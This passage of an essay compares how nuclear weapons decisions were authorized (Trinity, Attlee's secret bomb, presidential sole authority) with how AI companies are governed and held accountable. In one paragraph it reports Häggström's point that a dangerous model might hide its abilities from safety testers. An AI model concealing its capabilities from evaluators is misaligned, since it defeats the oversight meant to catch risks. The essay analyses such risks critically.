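This releases energy, which could heat the neighboring air and make more nitrogen fuse. But hot air also loses energy. The nuclei pass some of their heat to electrons, the electrons give it off as X-rays, and the X-rays escape because air is transparent to them. The reaction can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than the air radiates it away. The physicists expressed this as a safety factor:

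$$\text{safety factor} = \frac{\text{rate of energy loss}}{\text{rate of energy production}}$$

The reaction dies out if the factor is above 1. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller deliberately assumed a rate that was too high. Even so, the factor never fell below 1.6.

The 60% safety margin for life on Earth applied only at temperatures of billions of degrees. To endanger life on Earth, the bomb would have had to heat a ball of air 57 meters in radius to that temperature. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment for Pacing the Frontier* calculates that the first bomb was roughly a hundred million times too weak to do this.

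The essay replies to Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher who had warned about AI by writing that the Manhattan Project thought it might ignite the atmosphere and ran the test anyway. The essay calls this false, because the physicists had ruled the danger out before the Trinity test of July 1945. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists, later said that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible", as quoted in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

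Wiescher and Langanke are more cautious. They write that Bethe's estimates showed the first bomb wouldn't be hot enough to ignite the atmosphere, but that nobody could rule out ignition without measurements of the fusion rate. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wrote up their calculation only in 1946, the year after the test, and their report still ended by calling further work "highly desirable".

Compton remembered it differently again. In 1959 he told the writer Pearl Buck that it would have been better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind", and that he had let the work go ahead because the calculated odds were slightly below a limit. Nautilus and Discover give the figure as three in a million, while Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives one in three million. Bethe denied that any such probability had ever existed. If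 the higher figure was Compton's limit, then with about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945 he was prepared to accept

$$3 \times 10^{-6} \times 2.3 \times 10^{9} \approx 6{,}900$$

expected deaths, not far from the 8,000 that gave Häggström pause about GPT-5.

Bethe was right that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, and he probably had good grounds for his confidence in 1945. Trinity is therefore a weak example of people knowingly risking human extinction, but a better example of who gets to judge such a risk. A few physicists decided what evidence was good enough, and perhaps one of them chose the acceptable odds of ending human life. Most members of Congress didn't know about the bomb, so Congress could hardly have weighed the risk.

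The uncertainty mattered more for the hydrogen bombs of the 1950s. The 1946 report was reassuring about the bombs then under consideration but expressly made an exception for much larger ones, and hydrogen bombs could release up to a thousand times as much energy. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to finally measure the fusion rates. Alexander Zucker, one of the young scientists who measured them, recalled that for security reasons nobody told the team directly what the numbers were for. They found that nitrogen fuses less readily than Teller had assumed. The government kept the 1946 report secret until 1979.

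### Britain and France

Britain decided in peacetime to build an atomic bomb. In January 1947, a special committee made up of the prime minister, Clement Attlee, and five other ministers approved the project at its only meeting. Attlee left out Hugh Dalton and Stafford Cripps, the two ministers who had complained a few months earlier about the cost of atomic plants, and he didn't bring the question to the full Cabinet. Parliament learned of the decision in May 1948, when the defense minister mentioned atomic weapons in a brief answer to a question about weapons research. The government hid the cost in the budget of the Ministry of Supply. When Winston Churchill returned to office in 1951, he was astonished to find that Attlee's government had spent about £100 million on the bomb without telling Parliament.

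Attlee couldn't justify secrecy by citing a race with Hitler. He did lead an elected government with a large majority, and British prime ministers often settle defense matters in small committees. But he excluded the colleagues most likely to object, which suggests that he used secrecy partly to win an argument within his own government.

In France, work on the bomb advanced for several years before any government announced a decision. Prime Minister Félix Gaillard signed an order in April 1958 for a test in early 1960, and Charles de Gaulle, who took power soon afterwards, kept to the date. Parliament considered a law to fund a nuclear force only after the first bomb had gone off in the Algerian desert. The government then made the bill a question of confidence, which under the constitution meant it would pass unless an absolute majority of the National Assembly voted to bring the government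 down. The Senate rejected the bill. Opponents in the Assembly tried three times to bring the government down and failed, so the bill became law without the Assembly ever voting for it.

### Secret from birth

The political scientist Sterre van Buuren writes in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, an article on whether nuclear weapons are compatible with democracy, that voters in Britain, France and Sweden knew neither about the decision to pursue a bomb nor about its costs and risks. The United States, which van Buuren considers the most open of the nuclear states, took secrecy further than most in one respect, by treating all information about how to build nuclear weapons as "born secret", even if it came from unclassified sources. A physicist working alone with library books could therefore produce secret information that no official had seen. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine,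 *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, although its author had relied largely on public sources. The government dropped the case when another publication printed similar material.

Some of this secrecy has an obvious purpose. Governments should not publish bomb designs, and states also hide information to protect their weapons and keep their threats believable. Van Buuren argues that nobody can say how much secrecy these aims require, so officials tend to apply too much. The executive decides what to classify, and it would also face awkward questions if the information came out. American officials denied nuclear accidents, distorted the record of them and greatly understated what the arsenal cost. Voters would need this information to judge the risk, and most of it would be of little use to someone trying to build a bomb.

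US nuclear documents take an average of 57 years to become public, according to a figure van Buuren cites from the historian Matthew Connelly. At that rate, a memo from 1946 would become public in 2003. The official who wrote it would probably be dead by then, and voters could not use the memo to remove that official from office.

### Whether a later vote can authorize the program

Congress could debate the atomic bomb only after Truman announced its use on Hiroshima. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the weapons program from the Army to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, overseen by a joint committee of Congress. Congress has funded nuclear weapons ever since. If the original decision lacked proper authorization, the statute and later funding may have supplied it.

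Contract law, for comparison, lets a client ratify a deal after an agent has made it without permission, and the deal then binds the client as if it had been authorized from the start. Ratification is normally valid only if the client knows the important facts and is free to refuse.

Congress knew a good deal about the bomb when it passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, but the senators who wrote the act hadn't seen the Quebec Agreement of 1943. In that secret agreement, Roosevelt had promised Churchill that neither country would use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. The act cut Britain off from American atomic secrets. Brien McMahon, who led the senators, later told Churchill that there would have been no such act if they had seen the agreement. The act also gave the new secrecy rules the force of law, so later Congresses voted on the arsenal with only the information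 the executive chose to show them.

Congress was freer to refuse nuclear weapons in 1946 than in 1950. In 1946 it could have stopped making bombs at little risk, since no other country had one. By 1950 the Soviet Union did, and a vote against the arsenal would have left the United States facing a nuclear-armed rival without one. A program begun in secret can change the world so much that people no longer have the choice they would have had at the start. Even if they sincerely approve of the program later, that doesn't show they would have agreed to begin it.

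Van Buuren accepts that democracies continually consent to keeping nuclear arsenals by passing defense budgets, and notes that Congress had real influence over the kinds of weapons the United States built. But consent to having the weapons isn't consent to any particular use of them. A yearly vote is still much better than no vote, because a legislature that can cut off funding next year has some control over a continuing risk. I would therefore count the American arsenal as publicly authorized from 1946 onwards, though only in part and only by Americans.

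None of this applies retroactively to Trinity. Suppose Häggström's taxi driver jumps the bridge without asking his passengers and lands safely. They can forgive him afterwards, and may even be glad to have saved five minutes, but they can't give him permission for a risk that is already over. If he had missed, there would have been nobody to ask. Similarly, anyone who gambles with everyone's lives and expects approval afterwards can receive it only if the gamble succeeds.

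### Permission and disclosure in AI

In 1944 Congress voted to fund the atomic bomb without knowing about it. The public knows far more about today's AI companies, which advertise their products, and several of their leaders talk openly about the danger. Lawmakers in 2026 also know about frontier AI, but they have mostly not voted on whether anyone may build it.

Lawmakers' silence means that a company can release a model without breaking the law, but it isn't permission to impose the risk, even in the spirit of Locke's tacit consent. Lawmakers may be silent because they are deadlocked, because companies have lobbied them, or because they haven't made up their minds, and none of these is a decision that the risk is acceptable. The companies therefore lack even the limited authorization that Roosevelt gave Bush. But the public could still say no, which Engel's constituents couldn't do.

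Existing AI laws mostly require disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Companies may redact trade secrets or security details, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why. This is better than the nuclear "born secret" rule, because readers at least know that something is missing. The European Union's AI Act has, since August 2025, required makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess the risks and keep technical documentation for regulators, much of which the public never sees. Neither law requires a company to get a license before training a model.

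Companies were publishing such material before the law required it. With a new model, they usually release a system card, which describes the model's abilities and the tests they ran on it. They also publish safety frameworks. Häggström describes the first version of OpenAI's framework, from 2023, which the company wrote itself and could change. It rated each model from low to critical in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the ability to act autonomously. A model's overall rating was its highest in any area, and a high enough rating would stop OpenAI from releasing it.

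Häggström thinks that the tests behind these documents don't justify the confidence that companies place in them. No finite set of tests covers everything that millions of users will try. A model clever enough to be dangerous might also hide its abilities from the testers, so the results are reliable only if one already trusts the model. He points to OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which said that the model was "probably not yet capable of" copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and that "further research is needed" to understand the risks. He finds this eerily similar to the closing words of the ignition report, and says that in both cases people admitted they weren't sure and went ahead.

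The similarity is striking, but Häggström has the order of events wrong for Trinity. He presents the ignition report as available before the test, when it was written a year later. OpenAI's caveat did accompany the release. The evidence also differed in kind. The physicists had a physical reason why the reaction would die out, even under assumptions chosen to favor ignition, whereas OpenAI relied mainly on testers not having observed the behavior in question. However, OpenAI disclosed its doubts immediately, while the US government kept the ignition report secret for 33 years.

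In the same document, however, OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, its training data and the computing power used to train it, citing competition as well as safety. Competition gives companies a reason for secrecy that the Manhattan Project's contractors, who had signed their patents over to the government, didn't have.

The largest gap concerns unreleased models. In October 2026, Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI had posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Outsiders could study the proofs but not the system that wrote them. California's law required a public report only when a company released a model. For models used internally, developers had to send summaries of their risk assessments to a state emergency office, which kept them confidential. Yet thieves could steal a model before its release, and if the warnings about runaway AI are right, a model could also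 cause harm before then, so a system card published at release may come after the most dangerous part of the work.

Outsiders depend heavily on the companies' staff to learn about such models. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, the Associated Press reported. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models. He said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what OpenAI had told staff about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns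 or speaking out.

An outsider can't easily judge who is right without knowing what the researchers told METR, which OpenAI considers sensitive. Companies have legitimate secrets, and some employees mishandle them. But OpenAI wrote the rules, investigated the breach and imposed the penalty in a dispute about what an outside evaluator may learn about OpenAI's models. California's law protected employees who reported a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general or to federal authorities, but it isn't clear that this would cover a conversation with a private group like METR. Still, the three researchers could tell the press their side, while a Manhattan Project scientist who did the same would have risked prison.

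## Who controls the decision, and who has no vote on it

A legislature that funds missiles every year has agreed to own them, but it usually has no part in deciding whether to fire them. In the United States, the president alone makes that decision, a power called sole authority. As Gibbons notes, the president can use it from anywhere on Earth. An aide follows with a briefcase of launch equipment, nicknamed the football, and the president has a card, the biscuit, to prove who is giving the order.

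Van Buuren reports that in every nuclear state for which there is information, the executive decides whether to launch nuclear weapons. Usually one person decides, with at most a handful of officials, mainly military, as a check. In France two military officials verify the president's order, and in Israel two people have to authorize a launch.

Van Buuren asks whether citizens could have more control than this or whether nuclear weapons themselves rule it out. The standard is purely procedural. Voters must be able to control what their government does, whatever they use that control for, so a country that freely and knowingly voted for a nuclear war would meet it. Citizens can have representative control, which means they choose between candidates, know enough to judge them and can remove them. They can have pluralist control through parties, unions and other organizations that compete for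 influence. They can also have participatory control by acting directly, for instance by voting in a referendum or refusing to fight. A democracy needs at least one of these to work. Van Buuren concludes that none works well enough for nuclear weapons, but that states could fix some of the failures if they were willing to change their strategy.

### Why one person decides

The usual argument for sole authority is speed. An enemy's missiles could arrive within minutes of being detected, and they might destroy the country's own missiles or kill everyone with the authority to launch them. A government that wants to be sure of striking back must decide before the enemy's missiles land, which leaves no time to consult a parliament. Since an attack could come at any time, the emergency power has to be permanent.

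The argument from speed applies only to retaliation. A government considering using nuclear weapons first has much longer to decide. Van Buuren cites an American estimate from 1985 that a Soviet attack on Europe would leave Washington two or three days to decide whether to do so, which is enough time to consult a small group of legislators or judges in secret. The need for speed therefore can't explain why an American president may also start a nuclear war alone. Members of Congress have proposed bills to limit that power, and polls suggest that most Americans are uneasy about it.

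Even retaliation doesn't always have to be fast. It can't stop missiles that are already on their way. A large country might save lives by using it to destroy weapons the enemy has held back, but a small country might have little left to save. A 1954 estimate was that ten hydrogen bombs of 10 megatons each could effectively destroy the United Kingdom. For such a country, retaliation would matter mainly as a threat to prevent the attack, and the threat can work even if the retaliation would come later. Submarines at sea should survive a first strike and could fire days or weeks afterward. India has chosen to rely on delayed retaliation, which gives it time to re-form a government.

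A single strike on the capital could kill every elected person with authority to order a nuclear launch, so there may be no government left to restore. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister for the crew to open after an attack. France appears to have arranged for the power to pass to an unelected official whose identity is secret. Van Buuren sees a paradox in insisting that an elected leader give the order. The leader would have to give it before the bombs fall, without time to consult anyone else the voters elected.

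*Bomb Control*, a review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, favors taking land-based missiles off high alert as a partial remedy. The president would no longer have to fire them quickly to avoid losing them, and would have hours or days to confer with Congress and allies while submarines maintained the threat of retaliation. This wouldn't help if the first strike killed the president, but the option shows that sole authority is largely a choice. States accept it because nobody knows how certain retaliation must be to deter an enemy, and they would rather have too much certainty than too little.

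### Voting on a bluff

Even if voters can't take part in the decision to use nuclear weapons, they can choose the person who makes it. To choose well, they need some idea of what each candidate would do, but deterrence gives candidates a reason to hide this. Using nuclear weapons against a country that can destroy yours is rarely in your interest, so a sensible leader might threaten to use them without ever meaning to. The bluff fails if the enemy finds out. A candidate who would never use the weapons therefore has to talk as if they would, and voters can't learn the truth from what candidates say.

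A voter may want her country to keep its nuclear weapons but never use them. If both candidates say they would fire if they had to, and one is bluffing, she can't tell which. The bluffer can't admit it publicly without ruining the threat she wants to keep. Van Buuren argues that her vote can't count as consent to using the weapons, whichever candidate she picks. The country can't solve the problem by openly debating and agreeing to bluff, because its enemies would follow the debate.

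Voters arguably never know exactly what a leader would do in an emergency, so they elect someone whose judgment they trust. Nuclear weapons are to some extent an extreme case of this, but a leader who practices deterrence is also expected to hide their intentions. In most areas of policy, a candidate who does that is letting the voters down, and the voters may find out and punish them. With deterrence, the truth may never come out, because people criticize even former leaders who admit that they wouldn't have fired.

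A government could avoid the bluff by relying on existential deterrence, the theory that having the weapons is enough to deter enemies, whatever a leader says about using them. It could then promise its citizens never to launch. But citizens would have to believe both that the threat works and that nobody will ever carry it out, which van Buuren compares to doublethink.

AI companies can't use deterrence as an excuse for secrecy. If OpenAI decides not to release models above some level of danger, making that rule public doesn't weaken it, and probably makes it work better, because outsiders can then check whether the company followed it.

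### After the missiles land

States could rely less on sole authority and bluffing, and relax much of the secrecy around their arsenals, if they accepted a less certain deterrent. Van Buuren thinks other limits are inherent in the weapons and would remain under any strategy.

Citizens can't stop a nuclear war once it has begun, because a few people can launch an attack and the missiles land before anyone else can object. A conventional war needs soldiers and factory workers for months or years, and enough of them can end it by refusing to take part.

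Voters may not be able to punish a leader who starts a nuclear war. The leader might be dead, and the courts and election officials might be gone too. Survivors might not even know which side fired first, since false alarms have nearly led to nuclear war several times and each side could believe it was responding to an attack. American voters could judge Harry Truman for Hiroshima in the 1948 election because Japan couldn't strike back. But a leader who attacks a nuclear-armed enemy can't predict how bad the retaliation will be, so any such strike risks destroying the institutions that would have held the leader accountable.

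The prospect of an election does less to make a leader careful about a risk that could kill all the voters, because no one would be left to vote the leader out. The leader would presumably still be afraid of dying, but that fear would restrain a king just as much as an elected leader. Likewise, a board or regulator could not hold an AI company's chief executive to account if the company's own model had wiped it out.

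### A monarchy or a guardianship

The Harvard professor Elaine Scarry calls the arrangement a "thermonuclear monarchy" and thinks it has damaged American government as a whole. She explains why in Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy*. The US Constitution put two checks on war: Congress had to declare it and citizens had to fight it. She says that soldiers in effect ratify a war, and that the South lost the Civil War partly because 250,000 of its soldiers deserted. Nuclear weapons bypass both checks, she argues, because they are "out of ratio", meaning that they let a very small number of people kill a very large number. Scarry quotes John Locke's remark that it is much worse to be exposed to the arbitrary power of one man who commands 100,000 than to that of 100,000 single men.

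She also lists occasions on which presidents considered using the weapons. Dwight Eisenhower considered it twice, Lyndon Johnson once, and Richard Nixon three times outside Vietnam. John F. Kennedy, according to his defense secretary, came within a hair's breadth of nuclear catastrophe three times. The public knew about only one of the nine at the time, the Cuban missile crisis, and learned about the others 30 or 40 years later.

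In 1974, while Congress was considering whether to impeach him, Nixon told the press that he could go into his office and pick up the telephone, and in 25 minutes 70 million people would be dead. His defense secretary, James Schlesinger, later said he had asked commanders to check with him before acting on any unusual order from the White House. Schlesinger had no clear legal right to do this. His request may have made the country safer, but it replaced the judgment of an elected president with that of an unelected official.

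The reviewer in Issues in Science and Technology finds Scarry's history one-sided. Congress itself delegated the power to respond to emergencies, and presidents have talked informally with its leaders about using nuclear weapons when there was time. The Roman Republic also let one man rule in an emergency. Scarry points out that Congress hasn't formally declared war since the invention of atomic weapons, and says that losing responsibility for war left it "infantilized". But the United States fought long conventional wars in Korea and Vietnam without a declaration, even though Congress had plenty of time to vote on one, so the speed of missiles can't fully explain why Congress stopped declaring war.

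The same reviewer faults Scarry for ignoring the political scientist Robert Dahl, who published *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* in 1985. Dahl thought Americans had in practice handed decisions about nuclear weapons to a small group of guardians. Guardianship is Plato's idea that the people who know best should rule. Dahl argued that these decisions require moral judgment as well as the technical and partly secret knowledge that makes guardianship tempting. Knowing how many people a bomb would kill doesn't make a physicist any better at deciding how many deaths would be worth risking to defend an ally.

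Dahl's criticism of rule by expert guardians may apply better to planning a nuclear war than to launching one. Experts design the arsenal and write the war plans, but the president who gives the order is typically an amateur, chosen by voters for reasons that have little to do with nuclear strategy, and might be neither wise nor well informed. Scarry's term "monarchy" therefore describes the president's role better than Dahl's "guardianship."

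Voters have real control over the size of the arsenal but not over a launch. Defenders of the present system could accept most of the facts above and still call it democratic, because voters know that the president they elect will control the weapons, and Congress decides which weapons to buy and could pass a law against launching first. A democracy may also have good reason to keep a threat out of its own hands, because enemies would doubt a threat that depended on public opinion. Van Buuren agrees that delegation isn't undemocratic in itself, provided that people can hold the delegate to account. The power to launch doesn't meet this condition because nobody can correct a mistaken launch, whereas Congress can correct a mistake about the size of the arsenal in next year's budget.

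These defenses don't apply to the nuclear states that aren't democracies. Russia has more warheads than any other country, and its voters have no realistic way to remove Vladimir Putin. China and North Korea hold no competitive national elections. Pakistan holds elections, but its army dominates nuclear policy. If a state is better placed than a company to impose a civilization-scale risk because its citizens control it, these states lack most of that advantage.

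### Who can fire a chief executive

Gibbons compares the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons with the power of people like Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. She writes that they too are individuals whose decisions to release a model could eventually harm millions of people. She finds the nuclear analogy helpful here, although she thinks it misleads policymakers in other ways.

Comparing the chief executives of AI companies to a president who can order a nuclear launch makes the executives sound more powerful than they are. A launch order takes effect within minutes, whereas hundreds of people work for months to build a model, and in most companies the board can stop the work at any point by firing the chief executive. A board usually needs only a simple majority and doesn't have to give a reason. Removing an American president between elections requires at least two thirds of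 the Senate, which has never removed one.

In November 2023, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and its board had a duty to humanity and none to investors. On November 17, four of the six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion and had no seat on the board, offered to hire Altman and anyone who wanted to join him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Altman was chief executive again within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats. A law firm later found that the board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct didn't require his removal.

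OpenAI's board therefore had the legal power to fire Altman but couldn't keep him out. The employees decided the outcome, much as Scarry's soldiers could decide a war by deserting. Such participatory control hardly exists in the nuclear case, but an AI company can't build its next model if its researchers walk out. It is still a poor substitute for public control. The employees had chosen to work there, many of them owned a stake in the company, and they used their power to bring the chief executive back. They would also lose that power if AI models learned to do the researchers' jobs.

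OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, and a nonprofit foundation now appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Formally, people who don't answer to investors can again decide whether Altman keeps his job. It isn't clear that they could use that power against the staff's wishes any more successfully than the 2023 board did.

Anthropic has a more elaborate arrangement, which it disclosed in October 2026 when it applied to sell shares to the public. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that Anthropic has five classes of stock, only one of which the public can buy. A separate company owned by seven of the founders holds a single special share with 50.1% of the vote on nearly everything shareholders decide. This share gives no right to profits, so the founders keep control even if they give away almost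 all of their ordinary stock. Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, notes that the seven decide by majority, so any four of them can direct the vote.

But the founders don't choose most of the directors. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. If they wanted a new chief executive, they could appoint directors who would fire Amodei.

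It is hard to tell from outside how freely Anthropic's trustees can act. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a pseudonymous post from a few weeks before Anthropic filed its S-1, loops (2026) complained that the trust's founding agreement wasn't public. According to the post, the trust had four of the seven board seats at the time, but one was empty, which left three directors on each side. Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. After reading the S-1, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders could overrule the trust if the employees supported them. If that is right, a dispute between the trustees and Amodei could end much as OpenAI's did.

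The trust is a good example of what Dahl meant by guardianship. Anthropic says its trustees should be experts in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. In October 2026 the trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the trust is a "purpose trust", so the trustees serve a stated goal rather than particular people, as in most trusts. The trustees may well be wiser than the average voter, but the people whose lives are at stake didn't choose them and can't replace them.

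Anthropic keeps control away from its shareholders because they might push it to take more risks, and KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes how the company's structure insulates it from that pressure. The structure will outlast the founders' control. Their special share disappears once fewer than three of them have remained in the founders' company for 90 days, and the directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which will slow any attempt to replace the board. At Meta, by contrast, Mark Zuckerberg personally controls most of the votes, so neither the other shareholders nor a trust can remove him.

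This protects the companies from investors without giving the public any more control. The companies also can't claim that they need to act within minutes, which is the best excuse for the president's sole authority. A company that waits a month before releasing a model may lose customers to a rival, but it isn't facing a missile attack. It has time to consult a legislature, or at least an independent regulator, before doing something its own staff think might kill everyone.

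### The other 97 percent

About 245 million people were eligible to vote in the US presidential election of 2024. The world has about 8.3 billion people, so the share of humanity that can vote on who controls the American arsenal is

$$\frac{245 \text{ million}}{8{,}300 \text{ million}} \approx 3\%$$

Donald Trump won the 2024 US presidential election with about 77 million votes, less than 1% of humanity. The electorates of the United States, India, Britain, France and Israel total roughly 1.3 billion people, or 16% of humanity, but nearly three quarters of them are Indians, who have no vote on who controls American missiles.

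Whether this is an injustice depends on who is owed a vote. According to the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. This would explain why the taxi driver ought to ask his passengers before jumping the bridge. It would also give most of the world a say on the American nuclear arsenal, because a nuclear war could starve most of the world.

As it stands, the principle covers too much. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined four men who propose marriage to the same woman. Her answer will deeply affect all of them, but they don't get to vote on it. You also often can't tell who a decision will affect until you have made it. Robert Goodin has argued that the principle must therefore include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which for many questions means the whole world. A narrower version could cover only threats to interests as basic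 as staying alive. People living under the threat of nuclear war or runaway AI would still have a claim to a say, but the rejected suitors would not, because the woman's choice threatens nothing they have a right to.

The main rival is the all-subjected principle, which says that a state owes a vote only to the people it subjects to its laws. American police can arrest people in Ohio for breaking laws made in Washington, so people in Ohio should have a say in those laws. The police can't normally arrest a fisherman in Ghana for breaking them, so on this view he has no right to vote in American elections, however badly an American war might hurt him. He could still complain that the United States has wronged him by endangering him, but his complaint wouldn't be about democracy.

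Van Buuren argues that the two principles agree about nuclear weapons. Subjection to laws matters because of coercion, the use or threat of force to control what people do, and deterrence is a threat of force. It threatens whole populations, because nuclear weapons can't hit a government without also hitting its citizens. The United States, for instance, reserves the option of using them against countries that break their obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts the spread of nuclear weapons. Van Buuren thinks this gives the United States coercive power over other countries' choices about nuclear energy.

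This works well for people in countries that nuclear states are trying to influence, such as Ukrainians facing Russian threats, but it is hard to extend to all of humanity. Ghana has signed the treaty and has no plans to break it, and nobody in Washington is threatening the fisherman to change his behavior. If he starves after a war between the United States and Russia, he will be a bystander, and the all-affected principle fits that situation much better.

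On the all-affected principle, the fisherman has as good a claim to a say in what OpenAI releases as in what the US Air Force does. The all-subjected principle gives neither him nor Americans such a claim, because OpenAI makes no laws and doesn't threaten anyone. If the principle applied to companies at all, it would most naturally give a vote to employees, who have to follow orders. So, somewhat oddly, the all-subjected principle on van Buuren's reading is stricter with a nuclear state than with an AI company that puts just as many lives at risk.

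Under this principle, AI companies are still subject to public control, exercised by the states they operate in, and mostly by those states' voters. Americans, for example, are owed a vote on the laws that allow OpenAI to train its models, so they can demand stricter ones from Congress.

Anthropic comes close to recognizing the wider group in its legal form. It is a public benefit corporation, which it says must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct". If the company is right about the dangers of its technology, that last group could include everyone alive. But the company only has to consider their interests, which Dorfman and Harel's kindly ruler, who acts for the people but not in their name, could also claim to do.

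People have little control over another country's nuclear weapons, even when their own country hosts them. In the 1980s the United States secretly replaced nuclear weapons on Dutch territory, despite overwhelming public opposition and the biggest protests in Dutch history. The Netherlands is an ally under American nuclear protection, and its citizens could vote out their own government but not the US government, which controlled the weapons. Countries outside such alliances have tried to act together. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear state has joined it.

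An American president and the head of an American AI company can both put the lives of people outside the United States at risk, and neither will lose their job for ignoring what those people think. A democratic nuclear state is more accountable to the public than a company is, but almost entirely to its own citizens.

The people a state puts at risk often have more influence over it than they would over a company. When the United States risks a nuclear war, it risks the lives of about 340 million Americans, and most of the adults among them can vote. Nobody gets a vote in OpenAI just because its models might kill them. Foreigners also have governments that can bargain with a nuclear state. After fallout from hydrogen bomb tests in the Pacific contaminated a Japanese fishing crew in 1954, protests spread around the world, and in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed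 a treaty to stop testing in the atmosphere. Protesters outside those countries had some influence even though they had no vote on the tests. Anthropic can't sign a treaty with a foreign government, and foreigners who bought its shares couldn't outvote the founders. A project run by several governments might give outsiders more of a say, if those governments were willing to share control.

American voters could have more control over an AI company such as OpenAI than over the use of nuclear weapons, provided they elect people willing to use that control. Congress could pass a law this year that forbids training a dangerous model, and officials would have months to enforce it before the model was finished. If a president ordered a nuclear strike tonight, Congress would have no time to stop it. In both cases, people in other countries, such as a fisherman in Ghana, would depend on American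 voters.

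## Profit and national defense as reasons for imposing risk

A common complaint about AI companies is that they endanger everyone to make money, whereas a state with nuclear weapons is at least trying to defend its people. This complaint conflates several claims. Seeking profit might make the risk-taker morally worse. It might be unfair that the owners keep the gains while everyone shares the danger. Or a business might be less careful because safety costs money. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a greedy company could still run a safe plant, while a charity with selfless motives could cause a deadly accident.

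### The ambulance driver's bonus

Two ambulance drivers might speed through the same town with the same patient, one to save the patient and the other only for the bonus her employer pays for fast arrivals. Most of us would think less of the second driver. But both put a pedestrian in the same danger, and the same patient stands to benefit, so it's hard to see why the pedestrian would have a stronger complaint against one driver than the other. Cordelli might disagree, since she thinks lawmakers who pass a good law as a favor to donors carry out the donors' will. Her point concerns who is entitled to decide, though, and the driver's motive doesn't change the danger to the pedestrian.

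The motive is more useful for predicting what someone will do. The second driver would speed even with an empty ambulance if her employer still paid the bonus. Someone who built AI only for money would probably carry on after learning that the risk outweighed the benefit to the public. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes a January 2026 essay in which Dario Amodei warned of civilization-scale damage. According to Quartz, he called the trillions of dollars at stake in AI a "trap".

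Motives are usually mixed. Many people at AI companies sincerely want to cure diseases or keep the technology out of worse hands, and also want to be rich. States have mixed motives too. Ernest Bevin, Attlee's foreign secretary, wanted a British atomic bomb partly because he resented how his American counterpart had talked to him.

### Hansson's rule

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has a test for whether a risk is fairly distributed. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), he starts from people's right not to have risks imposed on them and asks what could override it.

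If a big enough benefit to anyone justified imposing a risk, a Swedish factory could pollute its neighbors' air as long as the rest of Sweden earned enough from it. If the benefit had to go to the person at risk, nobody could drive through Stockholm, because most residents gain nothing from a stranger's trip. Drivers can get around this with a trade in which you let me drive and I let you. In a more complicated trade, you might live near a factory whose product you never use, while someone who does use it lives near a factory that makes something for you.

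Hansson therefore considers allowing any risk that belongs to a social system from which the exposed person benefits. But this would permit a society in which a lower class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. His revised rule, which he calls preliminary, allows exposing a person to a risk only within an "equitable social system for risk-taking" that benefits that person.

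Hansson's approach differs from the usual method in risk analysis, which adds up everyone's benefits and risks and approves whatever has the better total. In one of his examples, gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The managers can send in the only available repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas over 10,000 neighbors, who would each have a 0.1% chance. On average, releasing the gas would kill ten people and sending the repairman would kill 0.9, but Hansson thinks a rational manager might still refuse to send him because it would be unfair to him. Hansson says totals are a good guide when there are many similar cases, as with seat belts, but that a nuclear war is too big to average out.

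### Protection for some, danger for everyone

The US nuclear arsenal both endangers and protects Americans. It gives Russia a reason to aim missiles at the United States, but it may also stop Russia from attacking. If deterrence works well enough, Americans benefit on balance. The arrangement is also roughly equitable among them, except perhaps for those who live near the missile silos in North Dakota.

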